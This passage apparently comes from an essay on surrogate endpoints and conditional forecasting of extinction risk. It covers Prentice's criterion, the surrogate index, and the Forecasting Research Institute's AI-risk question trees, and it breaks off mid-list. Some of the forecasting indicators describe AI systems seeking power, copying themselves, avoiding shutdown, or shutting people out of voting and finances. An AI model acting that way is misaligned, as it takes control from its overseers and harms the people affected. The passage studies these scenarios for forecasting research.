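A hypothetical example shows how all three can be true. Suppose half of untreated patients have frequent extra heartbeats, and 10 percent of them die within a year, compared with 2 percent of the other half. Overall, 6 percent die. A drug then reduces the share of patients with frequent extra beats from 50 to 10 percent. Based on the surrogate alone, we would expect deaths to fall to 2.8 percent. But if the drug also has a toxic effect that adds five percentage points to every treated patient's risk of death, deaths rise to 7.8 percent. The correlation among untreated patients was real, but it could not have been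 used to predict the drug's toxicity.

An early-warning indicator could mislead a government in the same way. Suppose two rival powers agree to pull back their ships and then, feeling less secure, put their nuclear missiles on higher alert. Clashes at sea become rarer. In the past, fewer clashes accompanied less danger, but this time the risk of nuclear war may have gone up.

### Prentice's criterion

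In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard for surrogates. According to *Informed decision-making*, a review of statistical methods for evaluating surrogates, he wanted a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to be an equally valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks his definition into four conditions:

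- the treatment affects the outcome;
- the treatment affects the surrogate;
- the outcome depends on the surrogate;
- for people with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome does not depend on the treatment.

The last condition is usually what people mean by Prentice's criterion. If T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, it requires that

P(T | S and Z) = P(T | S)

This is the same screening-off condition, applied to a treatment instead of a forecast. The hypothetical drug fails it because a patient with few extra heartbeats has a 2 percent risk of dying without the drug and a 7 percent risk with it.

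A surrogate can meet the criterion for one treatment and fail it for another, as the study of carotid thickness points out. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* also notes that a surrogate can satisfy Prentice's conditions even if the treatment's effect on it has no causal connection with the treatment's effect on the outcome, because the conditions don't account for common causes of the two.

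To check the criterion, researchers need data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome for the same patients, so they still have to wait for the outcome, which the surrogate was meant to avoid. That may be partly why *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a set of guidelines for medical researchers, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

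### How the surrogate index works

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines many short-term measures to try to make surrogacy more plausible. Karger and colleagues cite a 2019 version and describe it as a study of childhood interventions. The 2025 version uses class size as an illustration and tests the method on a job-training programme.

Suppose a government wants to know whether smaller classes help children finish high school, but so far has only their test scores. The method combines two sets of records.

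| Records | Treatment | Early outcomes | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Known | Known | Missing |
| Observational sample | Missing | Known | Known |

Both sets also include facts about people from before the treatment, such as age and education. The calculation has three steps:

1. In the observational sample, estimate how the final outcome depends on the early outcomes and background facts. The resulting prediction is the surrogate index. In symbols it is E[Y | S = *s*, X = *x*], the average final outcome Y among people with early outcomes *s* and background *x*.
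2. Use that formula to predict a final outcome for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the control group from the average prediction for the treated group.

If the formula is a weighted sum, the result is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose, with invented figures, that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the observational sample, each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage-point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 0.3 percentage-point higher chance. The estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points.

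For this to be the true effect, the treatment must be as good as randomly assigned within the experiment, and two further assumptions, surrogacy and comparability, must hold. Surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set of early outcomes, requires that smaller classes affect graduation only through things the scores capture. Comparability requires that people with the same scores and background have the same chance of graduating in both samples. Every combination of scores and background in the experiment must also occur in the observational sample, since otherwise that sample has no similar people from whom to estimate graduation rates.

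Athey and colleagues use online advertising to illustrate the danger of relying on a single surrogate. If a company learns from informative adverts that people who click tend to buy, it will overrate clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the website should reduce the error. Athey and colleagues see the same benefit in using several tests in schools, where teachers can train pupils for any single test.

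Nobody can test surrogacy or comparability with only the two samples, because neither sample records both treatment and final outcome for the same person. Researchers have to find a case where the missing information exists, hide it, and see how close the method's estimate comes to the one from the full data.

### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues found such a case in GAIN, a 1980s California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for 36 quarters. Over those nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside results and used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as their observational sample.

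They compared the surrogate index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was within 0.3 points of the true effect, while the naive estimate was nearly double the true effect. The programme had a large effect at first, which then faded. The index allowed for some of that fading because it estimated how much an early job improves later employment, based on records from the other counties. It was similarly accurate on earnings, with an estimate of 239 dollars a quarter compared with the true figure of 249.

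The result is impressive, but the test was easier than it looks because the six quarters of early data make up a sixth of the outcome, which is average employment over all 36 quarters. It was also clear only in hindsight that six quarters were enough. An analyst who had stopped after one quarter would have reported 1.1 points, with no way of knowing that this was far too low. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies, so that later researchers don't have to guess how much early data they need.

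They could also use the hidden data to test the assumptions. Surrogacy held up fairly well with six quarters of data, but comparability failed. Among people with the same background and early outcomes, long-run employment was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than elsewhere, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The estimated treatment effect was still accurate, probably because much of the gap applied to both treated and untreated people and cancelled out when one group was subtracted from the other. A forecast of Riverside's employment rate itself would have kept that error, because it involves no such subtraction.

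Athey and colleagues need to assume both surrogacy and comparability to tell from the early data whether the programme helped or did harm. If they drop only surrogacy, the effect on employment could be anywhere from −18.6 to 12.4 points. If they drop only comparability, it could be anywhere from −7.6 to 19.4 points.

### Tests on other long-run results

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a broader test on nine randomised trials from poorer countries. The trials studied treatments such as cash transfers, deworming and psychotherapy, and had results from 5 to 20 years after treatment. For each trial, the researchers hid the treated group's long-run results, built an index from the control group, and compared its estimate with the true effect.

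All ten versions of the index gave estimates that were too low on average. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, and the preferred version underestimated it by 0.05, or nearly half. The shortfall was greater for larger effects. When the true effect was 0.3 standard deviations, the typical estimate was about 0.09. These errors arose under favourable conditions, because both samples came from the same trial, which makes it about as safe as it can be to assume they are comparable.

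Bernard and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to unmeasured pathways. If deworming raises adult income partly through social skills, and the researchers recorded only schooling, the index leaves out the gain from social skills. Prediction formulas also tend to pull predicted outcomes towards the average, which shrinks the predicted difference between the groups. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index's estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect.

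That suggestion may not be safe elsewhere, because other researchers expect errors in the opposite direction. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) notes that people who receive one investment often receive more later. The later investments improve the final outcome, but the index attributes that improvement to the early results, so it overstates what a new treatment will do on its own. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that unmeasured causes shared by the early and final outcomes can also lead to overestimates, or even to the surrogate paradox. Statisticians are still developing corrections for these causes, as in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026).

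The index has done better over short spans in business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates made after the first month were indistinguishable from the effects on revenue over 18 months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared two-week predictions with two-month results at Netflix. The two-month results supported 79 percent of the changes that the index marked as clear gains, but the index missed 35 percent of the changes that those results supported. Netflix runs experiments constantly, so it can measure these error rates and decide whether faster answers are worth the mistakes.

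Bernard and colleagues also found no clear relation between the size of the error and the number of years between the surrogates and the outcome. That is mildly encouraging for forecasting, but their longest trial ran for 20 years, and they note that researchers tend to return to trials whose early effects look likely to last. Indices that predicted people's final outcomes well were not clearly better at estimating the effect of the treatment, even though the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92. Family wealth, for instance, may predict a child's adult income very well, but a deworming pill doesn't change family wealth, so the prediction can be useless for judging the pill.

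### The sample that extinction forecasters lack

A tournament organiser could not complete the first step of the surrogate index, which is to estimate how extinction depends on indicators such as naval clashes or disease outbreaks. She would need data on many past civilisations, including some that had died out, but she has data on only one, which has survived every year so far. A regression on that record would give every indicator a coefficient of zero because the outcome never varies, so she could not use it to learn which indicators matter.

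She can ask experts how likely extinction is with and without each indicator, as in a conditional tree. Their answers replace the coefficients that Athey and colleagues estimated from data on 13,725 people. The arithmetic is then straightforward, but the link between indicator and outcome is now a judgment. The success of the job-training index supports the idea that early results can predict later ones once someone has measured the connection. It gives little reason to trust a cluster of extinction indicators, because no one has measured their connection to extinction.

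Some of the difficulties in medicine matter less to a forecaster who only wants to know the probability of extinction. She doesn't need Prentice's criterion, because she isn't estimating the effect of a treatment. A stable correlation is enough, but she then depends entirely on comparability, which requires a given reading of the indicators to mean the same thing in the future as in the past cases she learned from. She also wants the level of the risk rather than a difference between two groups, so she can't count on errors cancelling as they seem to have done in Riverside. A government that wants to know whether its own policy has reduced the risk needs surrogacy as well as comparability.

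Comparability failed a statistical test between counties in the same state, programme and decade, and no one can run that test for extinction. The requirement that every combination of early results has occurred before also cannot be met, because new technology may well create unprecedented situations before 2100.

### Smaller disasters as a substitute

Researchers can learn from disasters that stopped well short of extinction. Pandemics are the most promising case because there have been many and their death tolls vary enormously. Researchers can check which features of an early outbreak, such as its spread between people without symptoms, were associated with large death tolls later. This is a first step based on observed outcomes, but only for pandemics of the sizes on record.

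Extrapolating from those sizes to extinction is difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance this century of a new pandemic that kills at least 50 million people, and a 2 percent chance that such a pandemic goes on to kill a tenth of humanity. Historical data are of some use in estimating the first figure and a little in estimating the second. But informed people could put the chance that a pandemic of that size kills everyone anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. The risk of extinction by this path is then somewhere between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 25 million. Better data on ordinary pandemics would improve the first two figures but would not narrow that ten-thousandfold range.

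Researchers could instead fit a curve to the death tolls of past pandemics and extend it. The result depends heavily on how steeply the curve falls. If the share of pandemics exceeding a given toll is inversely proportional to that toll, then about 1 in 8,000 of those that kill at least a million people would kill all eight billion. If the share is inversely proportional to the square root of the toll, the figure is about 1 in 90. A few dozen large pandemics may not be enough to tell which slope is right. Both calculations also assume that the same curve holds up to eight billion deaths. It might not, because small isolated populations could survive a disease that killed nearly everyone else, and someone could design a pathogen unlike any in the record.

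Doctors have struggled with much smaller extrapolations. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the drugs in the arrhythmia trial, argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's results from heart-attack survivors to people with other heart conditions without direct evidence. Those two groups of patients probably have more in common than a natural virus that kills one person in a hundred and an engineered virus meant to kill everybody.

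Nuclear near-misses are a weaker substitute because none of the false alarms and crises since 1945 led to nuclear war, so researchers can't use them to learn which features make a crisis lead to war. They do put a loose limit on the average danger. If there had been 20 independent and equally dangerous near-misses, a 14 percent chance of war in each would still have left a 5 percent chance of avoiding war every time. The record would therefore be compatible with any risk from almost zero to about 14 percent per near-miss. To estimate the risk of extinction, forecasters would also have to judge whether a nuclear war would kill everyone.

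Governments also respond to pandemics and false alarms, so the next event of the same size may pose a different risk.

Smaller disasters are still useful for ruling out bad indicators. Organisers could choose several early signs of a dangerous outbreak and check whether they distinguish the outbreaks that killed millions from those that died out. An indicator that failed would need a strong argument for why it should work at a larger scale. One that passed would have good support for pandemics of a familiar size, but forecasters would have to judge how far to trust it for larger ones.

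## How indicators are chosen and whether they separate rival views

Researchers choose indicators of extinction by asking informed people what would change their minds. In 2022 Karger and colleagues proposed that teams of forecasters do this by building conditional trees. The Forecasting Research Institute, which includes Karger and Tetlock, has since tried the method on the risk of human extinction from AI.

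### Building and grading a tree

A team starts from the target outcome and looks for earlier events that people could check within a few years and that would most change its estimate of that outcome's probability. It arranges these events in order as a tree. Forecasters then estimate the probability of each event on every branch and of the target outcome at the end of each path.

Karger and colleagues suggest that teams practise on games such as Battleship, where researchers can compare a team's questions with those of an ideal reasoner. Nobody can make that comparison for extinction, so a panel of superforecasters grades each tree before any of its events have resolved. The grade is the Evidence Ratio. For an event A and a target outcome X, it is

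|mean P(X | A) − mean P(X | not A)| / (ε + [SD P(X | A) + SD P(X | not A)] / 2)

The numerator is the gap between the panel's average forecasts on the two branches. The denominator is the average disagreement within a branch, measured by the standard deviation (SD), which is how widely individual forecasts spread around their average. The small constant ε keeps the ratio finite when everyone agrees. A high ratio means the panel thinks the event matters and broadly agrees on how much.

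Karger and colleagues give examples of a good and a bad question tree, both about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The good tree starts with whether an AI system will score above 70 percent on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030, while the bad tree starts with whether the Red Sox will win the World Series. The next question in both trees is whether annual global economic growth will exceed 15 percent by 2045.

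| First event | Chance of fast growth | Risk with fast growth | Risk without it | Risk on the whole branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes 70% on APPS | 45% | 20% | 8% | 13.4% |
| AI does not pass | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Red Sox win | 15% | 15% | 8% | 9.05% |
| Red Sox do not win | 15% | 15% | 8% | 9.05% |

The last column is an average weighted by the chance of fast growth. For the first row, it is 0.45 × 20 + 0.55 × 8 = 13.4 percent. The table puts the higher risks on the branch where AI codes well, which fits Karger and colleagues' description of that branch as leading to a more threatening world. If the two pairs of risks were swapped, the branch averages would be 2.8 and 9.2 percent, and good coding results would point to lower risk.

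The gap between the coding branches is 12 points. If the panel's forecasts had standard deviations of 4 points on one branch and 1 on the other, the Evidence Ratio would be 12 / 2.5, or 4.8. With standard deviations of 12 and 3, it would fall to 1.6. The baseball question's ratio would be about zero in both cases.

The numbers in the trees are only illustrations and don't reflect one consistent set of beliefs. The coding tree gives its two branches equal chances, so it implies an overall risk of 7.4 percent, while the baseball tree implies 9.05 percent for the same catastrophe. Organisers would have to ask a real panel to reconcile such totals.

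AI systems have improved so much at programming since 2022 that one could very probably score above 70 percent on APPS today. It would be harder to determine when a system first passed that threshold, because the tree doesn't specify whether the score must cover the easy problems, the competition problems or both, or how many attempts a system gets at each problem. Someone who accepted the tree and judged the threshold met should now put the risk of catastrophe at 13.4 percent instead of 7.4 percent. The second question won't be answered until 2045.

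### Why an indicator must be likely as well as informative

The Evidence Ratio leaves out the probability of the event. Suppose a panel puts the risk of extinction at 50 percent after a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo and 2 percent without one, with standard deviations of 10 and 2 points. The ratio is 48 / 6, or 8, much higher than for the coding question, even though the attack almost certainly won't happen. That is why Karger and colleagues want an indicator to be reasonably likely as well as informative.

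McCaslin and colleagues use a measure that takes account of both. The value of information is the average amount a person expects to learn about the target outcome from the indicator's result:

P(A) × D(A) + P(not A) × D(not A)

Each D is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a result moves the person's estimate. If it moves from *q* to *p*,

D = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

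The total is the mutual information I(A; X). McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the entropy of the person's original estimate, because someone who is already nearly certain has less to learn. The result is the percentage of the person's uncertainty that the indicator is expected to remove. A score of 100 percent would be as good as knowing for certain whether humanity will go extinct. The coding question in the 2022 tree scores about 11 percent.

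One superforecaster's answer shows how the two requirements work together. The forecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1 percent and gave an event a 0.5 percent chance of happening by 2030. If it happened, the risk estimate would rise a hundredfold, to 10 percent. The indicator scored 25 percent, because half of the extinction risk the forecaster estimated lay in futures where the event occurred. If the forecaster had given the event a 1 in 100,000 chance, with the same hundredfold jump, the score would have been about 0.05 percent.

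### Asking experts what would change their minds

McCaslin and colleagues tested the method in a project from May 2022 to October 2023. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, one at a time, for about an hour each. The target outcome was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

Each person first estimated the probability of that outcome. They then proposed events at successive dates, often 2030, 2050 and 2070, that would substantially change their estimate, and said what the new estimate would be. The interviewers wanted events with at least a 10 percent chance of happening, either outright or given an earlier event in the tree. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

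The researchers found the 21 experts through their own funders and contacts. Thirteen of the experts put the risk of extinction from AI above 10 percent, and only one put it below 1 percent. The median expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants, put it at 3 percent. The indicators therefore mostly reflect what people who were already worried about AI would look for.

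A separate team turned the experts' remarks into 75 questions that a referee could settle. One expert had worried about a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control over their own lives. The team counted any of several measurable events as this warning shot, such as AI systems in some country freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of the population for a year, or keeping at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens out of a national election. It also adjusted thresholds to avoid questions with nearly certain answers.

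Some questions depended on a person's opinion. One asked whether the philosopher Joe Carlsmith would say he was at least 90 percent confident that a particular kind of advanced AI existed. A referee could easily resolve this question, but the answer would depend partly on what changed Carlsmith's mind.

The interviews did turn up matters that public forecasters had neglected. One of the researchers compared 31 of the experts' suggestions about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with questions on existing forecasting sites. Existing questions fully or mostly covered only two of the suggestions. The experts also liked to combine conditions in one question, such as heavy investment in AI and poor progress on safety, which a typical site would have split into separate questions. A combined question can be more informative than its parts, but it is harder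 to forecast.

Grading 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. The researchers then chose a shorter list, and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question in it. Eleven concerned experts each answered three or six questions from that list.

In the quick round, the researchers' colleagues stood in for the experts and guessed their views badly. One question the researchers picked at random from the bottom half of the ranking came second among the experts' 2030 questions. The questions most informative to the experts may therefore be among the 64 they never saw.

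### Which questions scored best

The table gives the average percentage of uncertainty that people expected each indicator to remove.

| Indicator and deadline | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (2050) | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, finances or housing (2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
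| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that has sought power (2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge an extinction-level germ feasible and cheap (2030) | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI investment is high and signs of safety are poor (2070) | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists (2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI matches human intelligence (2040, from a public site) | 0.1% | 4.2% |

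McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters to grade ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average about nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but chance could more easily explain that difference (p = 0.10).

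The ninefold advantage is small in absolute terms. The interview questions for 2030 removed about 1.2 percent of the uncertainty on average, and the popular ones about 0.1 percent. The popular questions were also easy to beat, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, because people who use forecasting sites choose questions that interest them and aren't trying to learn about extinction.

Single respondents had a large effect on the scores. The person who expected a hundredfold jump was answering the question about AI shutting people out of voting and finances. Without that answer, the question's average among superforecasters falls from 3.6 to about 0.5 percent. The top question, about a million deaths, also depended on one strong opinion. The general result depends less on single answers than the ranking does. Without the voting question, the other interview questions for 2030 still score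 about seven times as high as the popular ones. But after correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions in the ranking, so we can't tell which indicator is best.

The concerned experts expected to learn far more from later questions than from early ones. Their average score was 5.9 percent for questions due between 2040 and 2070, against 0.63 percent for those due by 2030. They thought the answers to the early questions would remove less than 1 percent of their uncertainty, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn about 2100 from events in the next few years. The superforecasters saw little difference between early and late questions, but their scores were low for most questions in both groups.

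The groups sometimes disagreed about whether an event would raise or lower the risk. If no aligned artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, the experts would on average multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the event as a sign that no general AI of any kind had arrived. The experts presumably took it to mean that powerful AI existed and nobody had made it safe.

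Learning how such a question resolves could push the two groups further apart. An organiser who wants to settle their disagreement would do better to split the question in two, asking first whether general AI exists and then whether it is aligned.

This example also shows why a government can't decide what to do from an indicator's conditional forecasts. They describe which events a forecaster thinks tend to occur together, and McCaslin and colleagues didn't ask whether one caused the other. If an indicator is that independent testers find a dangerous ability in an AI system, a government could prevent that finding by banning the tests, but the system would still have the ability.

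### What happens when several indicators resolve

To build a full tree, McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of outcomes for four leading indicators: the exclusion from voting and finances, the cheap extinction-level germ, the million deaths and the power-seeking AI. If all four events happened, the group's estimate of extinction from AI would rise to 10.7 times its starting level, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times. Forecasters can therefore expect a cluster of indicators to change their estimates much more than most single questions do. But even the worst combination would only raise this group's estimate from about 1 percent to about 10 percent, which is still below the 16.8 percent that the concerned experts gave on average before any of the events had happened.

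The superforecasters' average starting estimate had itself risen, from 0.25 percent in July 2023 to 0.94 percent in the survey of combinations the following year. Most of them hadn't changed their minds, but one had gone from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and another from 1 to 4.2 percent. McCaslin and colleagues think events in the intervening months, or the exercise of working through the scenarios, may explain the rise. The average nearly quadrupled before any of the four indicators had resolved, and few of the indicators on the list would have moved it as much.

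Many of the superforecasters also struggled to give consistent answers, often putting the overall risk of extinction lower than their conditional estimates allowed. For example, a forecaster who gives an event a 50 percent chance, and extinction a 4 percent chance if it happens, must put the overall risk at 2 percent or more, because 0.5 × 4 = 2. The survey included a check for this, and forecasters who failed it were asked to revise their answers. Revising removes the contradiction but doesn't show which number was wrong, and an indicator's score can depend heavily on which number the forecaster changes.

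### Rival camps and the search for a decisive question

A single indicator could still be valuable if it settled an argument. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for one in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Institute summarises the study in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

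The researchers recruited 22 people in 2023. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts suggested by the project's funder and members of the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and proposed indicators that would mostly resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The long-run question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

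| Median estimate of the risk | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

McCaslin and colleagues describe the Institute's measure of how well an indicator would resolve a disagreement between two people, called the value of discrimination. The researchers first measure how far apart the two people's estimates are, using the same divergence as before. They then calculate how far apart the estimates would be after a yes and after a no, and average the two results, weighting each by the probability of that answer. If the two people disagree about how likely a yes is, the researchers use a compromise between their probabilities. The value of discrimination is the initial divergence minus this average.

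One of the best indicators for 2030 was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent. The indicator is still relevant to both sides' beliefs, because the sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments about AI but said that real demonstrations would move them, and the concerned participants would be relieved if years passed without any.

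Closing such a gap with a near-term question is mathematically hard. If a consistent forecaster expected her estimate to rise or fall, she would already have changed it. Her current estimate must therefore equal the average of the estimates she would hold if the indicator did or didn't occur, weighted by the chance she gives each outcome. It follows that the gap between the two people's estimates, measured in percentage points, can shrink on average only if they also disagree about how likely the indicator is.

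In an invented example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25 percent and the chance of the indicator occurring at 80 percent. She would move her risk estimate to 27 percent if it occurred and 17 percent if it didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1 percent and the chance of the indicator occurring at 20 percent, and he would move his risk estimate to 0.3 percent if it occurred and 0.05 percent if it didn't. The gap between their risk estimates, now 24.9 points, would widen to 26.7 if the indicator occurred, because she would move up by more points than he would, and narrow to about 17 if it didn't. At a compromise chance of 50 percent that the indicator occurs, the expected gap is 21.8 points, about 12 percent smaller than today's.

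Now suppose the sceptic agrees that the indicator has an 80 percent chance of a yes. To keep his overall estimate at 0.1 percent, he might move to 0.12 percent after a yes and 0.02 percent after a no. The expected gap is then 0.8 × 26.88 + 0.2 × 16.98, which is again 24.9 points. Both people would learn something, but neither would expect the gap to narrow on average.

The indicator in the first version of this example would also have a low Evidence Ratio, about 0.5, if half the panel were concerned and half were sceptics. The average forecasts on the two branches would be 5 points apart, but the standard deviations would average about 11 points because the camps start so far apart. Organisers who choose questions by this measure would do better to calculate it separately for each camp, as McCaslin and colleagues did with value of information.

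The search for indicators helped explain why the camps disagree more than it reduced their disagreement. The Institute found that different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the disagreement. Both camps thought AI would very likely outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But they differed widely on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

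The two sides gave fairly close estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, with the concerned at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent. Severe harm covered extinction, huge falls in population and very low human well-being. Much of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about when harm would happen, and events before 2030 could be consistent with either side's view.

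The camps also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought of how the arrival of humans had wiped out many large animals, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A list of shared questions can hide these differences. The forum post *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that a forecaster also put her own probabilities into a rival's full breakdown of the problem. She might find that she rejects only one of the rival's steps.

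One highly informative indicator for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The Institute thinks this is most likely because people would take such a change as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. But if everyone in a group reacts to everyone else's views, a shift in opinion could spread without much new evidence about AI.

The gap narrowed more during the eight-week project than the researchers expected the METR question to narrow it by 2030. The concerned group's median fell by 5 points, though many participants didn't credit the arguments they had heard. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk since the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

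### When an indicator resolves early

Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's AI indicators won't resolve until 2030 or later, but its work on biological weapons includes a question about an earlier year. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a 2025 study of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

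The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if LLMs had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. If we treat these medians as one person's beliefs and the 0.3 percent as an overall forecast, that person could give the abilities at most a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2028, since 20 percent of 1.5 is 0.3.

Most of the experts did not expect an LLM to match the virologists until about 2030 or later. Tests in 2025 suggested that OpenAI's o3 model, released that April, already had. XPT participants had similarly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on several benchmarks. On the experts' own figures, the o3 result should have moved their risk estimate most of the way towards 1.5 percent, though not necessarily all the way, because that figure was conditional on several abilities and the virology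 test measured only one.

The best evidence on how people's estimates moved afterwards concerns a different result, from a randomised trial that a group called Active Site ran in mid-2025 to see whether access to LLMs makes people better at laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, after seeing the results, most of the forecasters slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also said that if LLMs made people five times as successful in a future trial, they would associate that with a doubling of the risk.

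It makes sense that the two indicators had different effects. An LLM that answers virologists' questions well may still be little help to someone with no lab experience, and the trial came closer to measuring the danger. A forecaster who had raised her estimate fivefold after the virology test could reasonably have lowered it a little after the trial. So we can't tell from the small drop after the trial whether the experts had kept to their earlier conditional forecasts. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people the same question before and after the virology result, and preferably before the trial as well.

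The forecasters' estimates also moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The AI camps converged less in eight weeks of argument, which suggests that experiments can settle some disagreements that discussion can't. But because the forecasters saw both the results and one another's forecasts, we can't tell how much of the convergence came from the evidence and how much from a wish to conform. Forecasters who agree on the risk in 2028 may also still disagree about 2100.

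McCaslin and colleagues suggest a more direct check, which is to return to the participants as the 2030 questions resolve and compare their new estimates of extinction with the ones their trees implied. If a superforecaster had said that an event would triple her estimate, and it happened and her estimate stayed the same, she would have mispredicted her own reaction. Such a result would cast doubt on the value-of-information scores, which depend entirely on how people expect to react. Passing the check wouldn't show that a forecaster's estimates were accurate, because she could raise her estimate exactly as she had predicted and be wrong about the danger both times.

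Conditional forecasts are even harder to check against events. Once an indicator occurs, researchers must wait until 2100 to test the forecast that assumed it would occur, and can never test the one that assumed it wouldn't.

Researchers can learn more from subjects in which the target outcome happens quickly and often. The Institute has run a conditional-tree experiment on baseball games, which lets researchers compare hundreds of conditional forecasts with results within a season. If forecasters misjudged how much an early lead changes a team's chances, that would be a reason to distrust their conditional forecasts about extinction too. Judging it well would be a weaker reason to trust those forecasts, because the forecasters would have seen thousands of games and no extinctions.

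## Whether accurate near-term forecasters can be trusted on long-run risk

To test whether accurate near-term forecasters can be trusted on long-run risk, researchers need people who have forecast both near and distant events. In the XPT, a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 and predicted dozens of nearer events. By mid-2025, the Institute could score some of the nearer predictions. Nobody knows whose estimates for 2100 are right, but the Institute could check whether the more accurate participants held different views about 2100 from the rest.

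### How the tournament worked

The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biological, nuclear or other large-scale risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the AI results, though some accounts reverse the two numbers.

The experts were probably not typical of their fields. Commenters on the Institute's 2023 post, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, quote a finding from its full report that about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. They also note that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters. Experts who found the exercise pointless may have been the most likely to leave.

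The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts, to discuss the questions and revise their answers.
3. The organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and participants debated and revised again.
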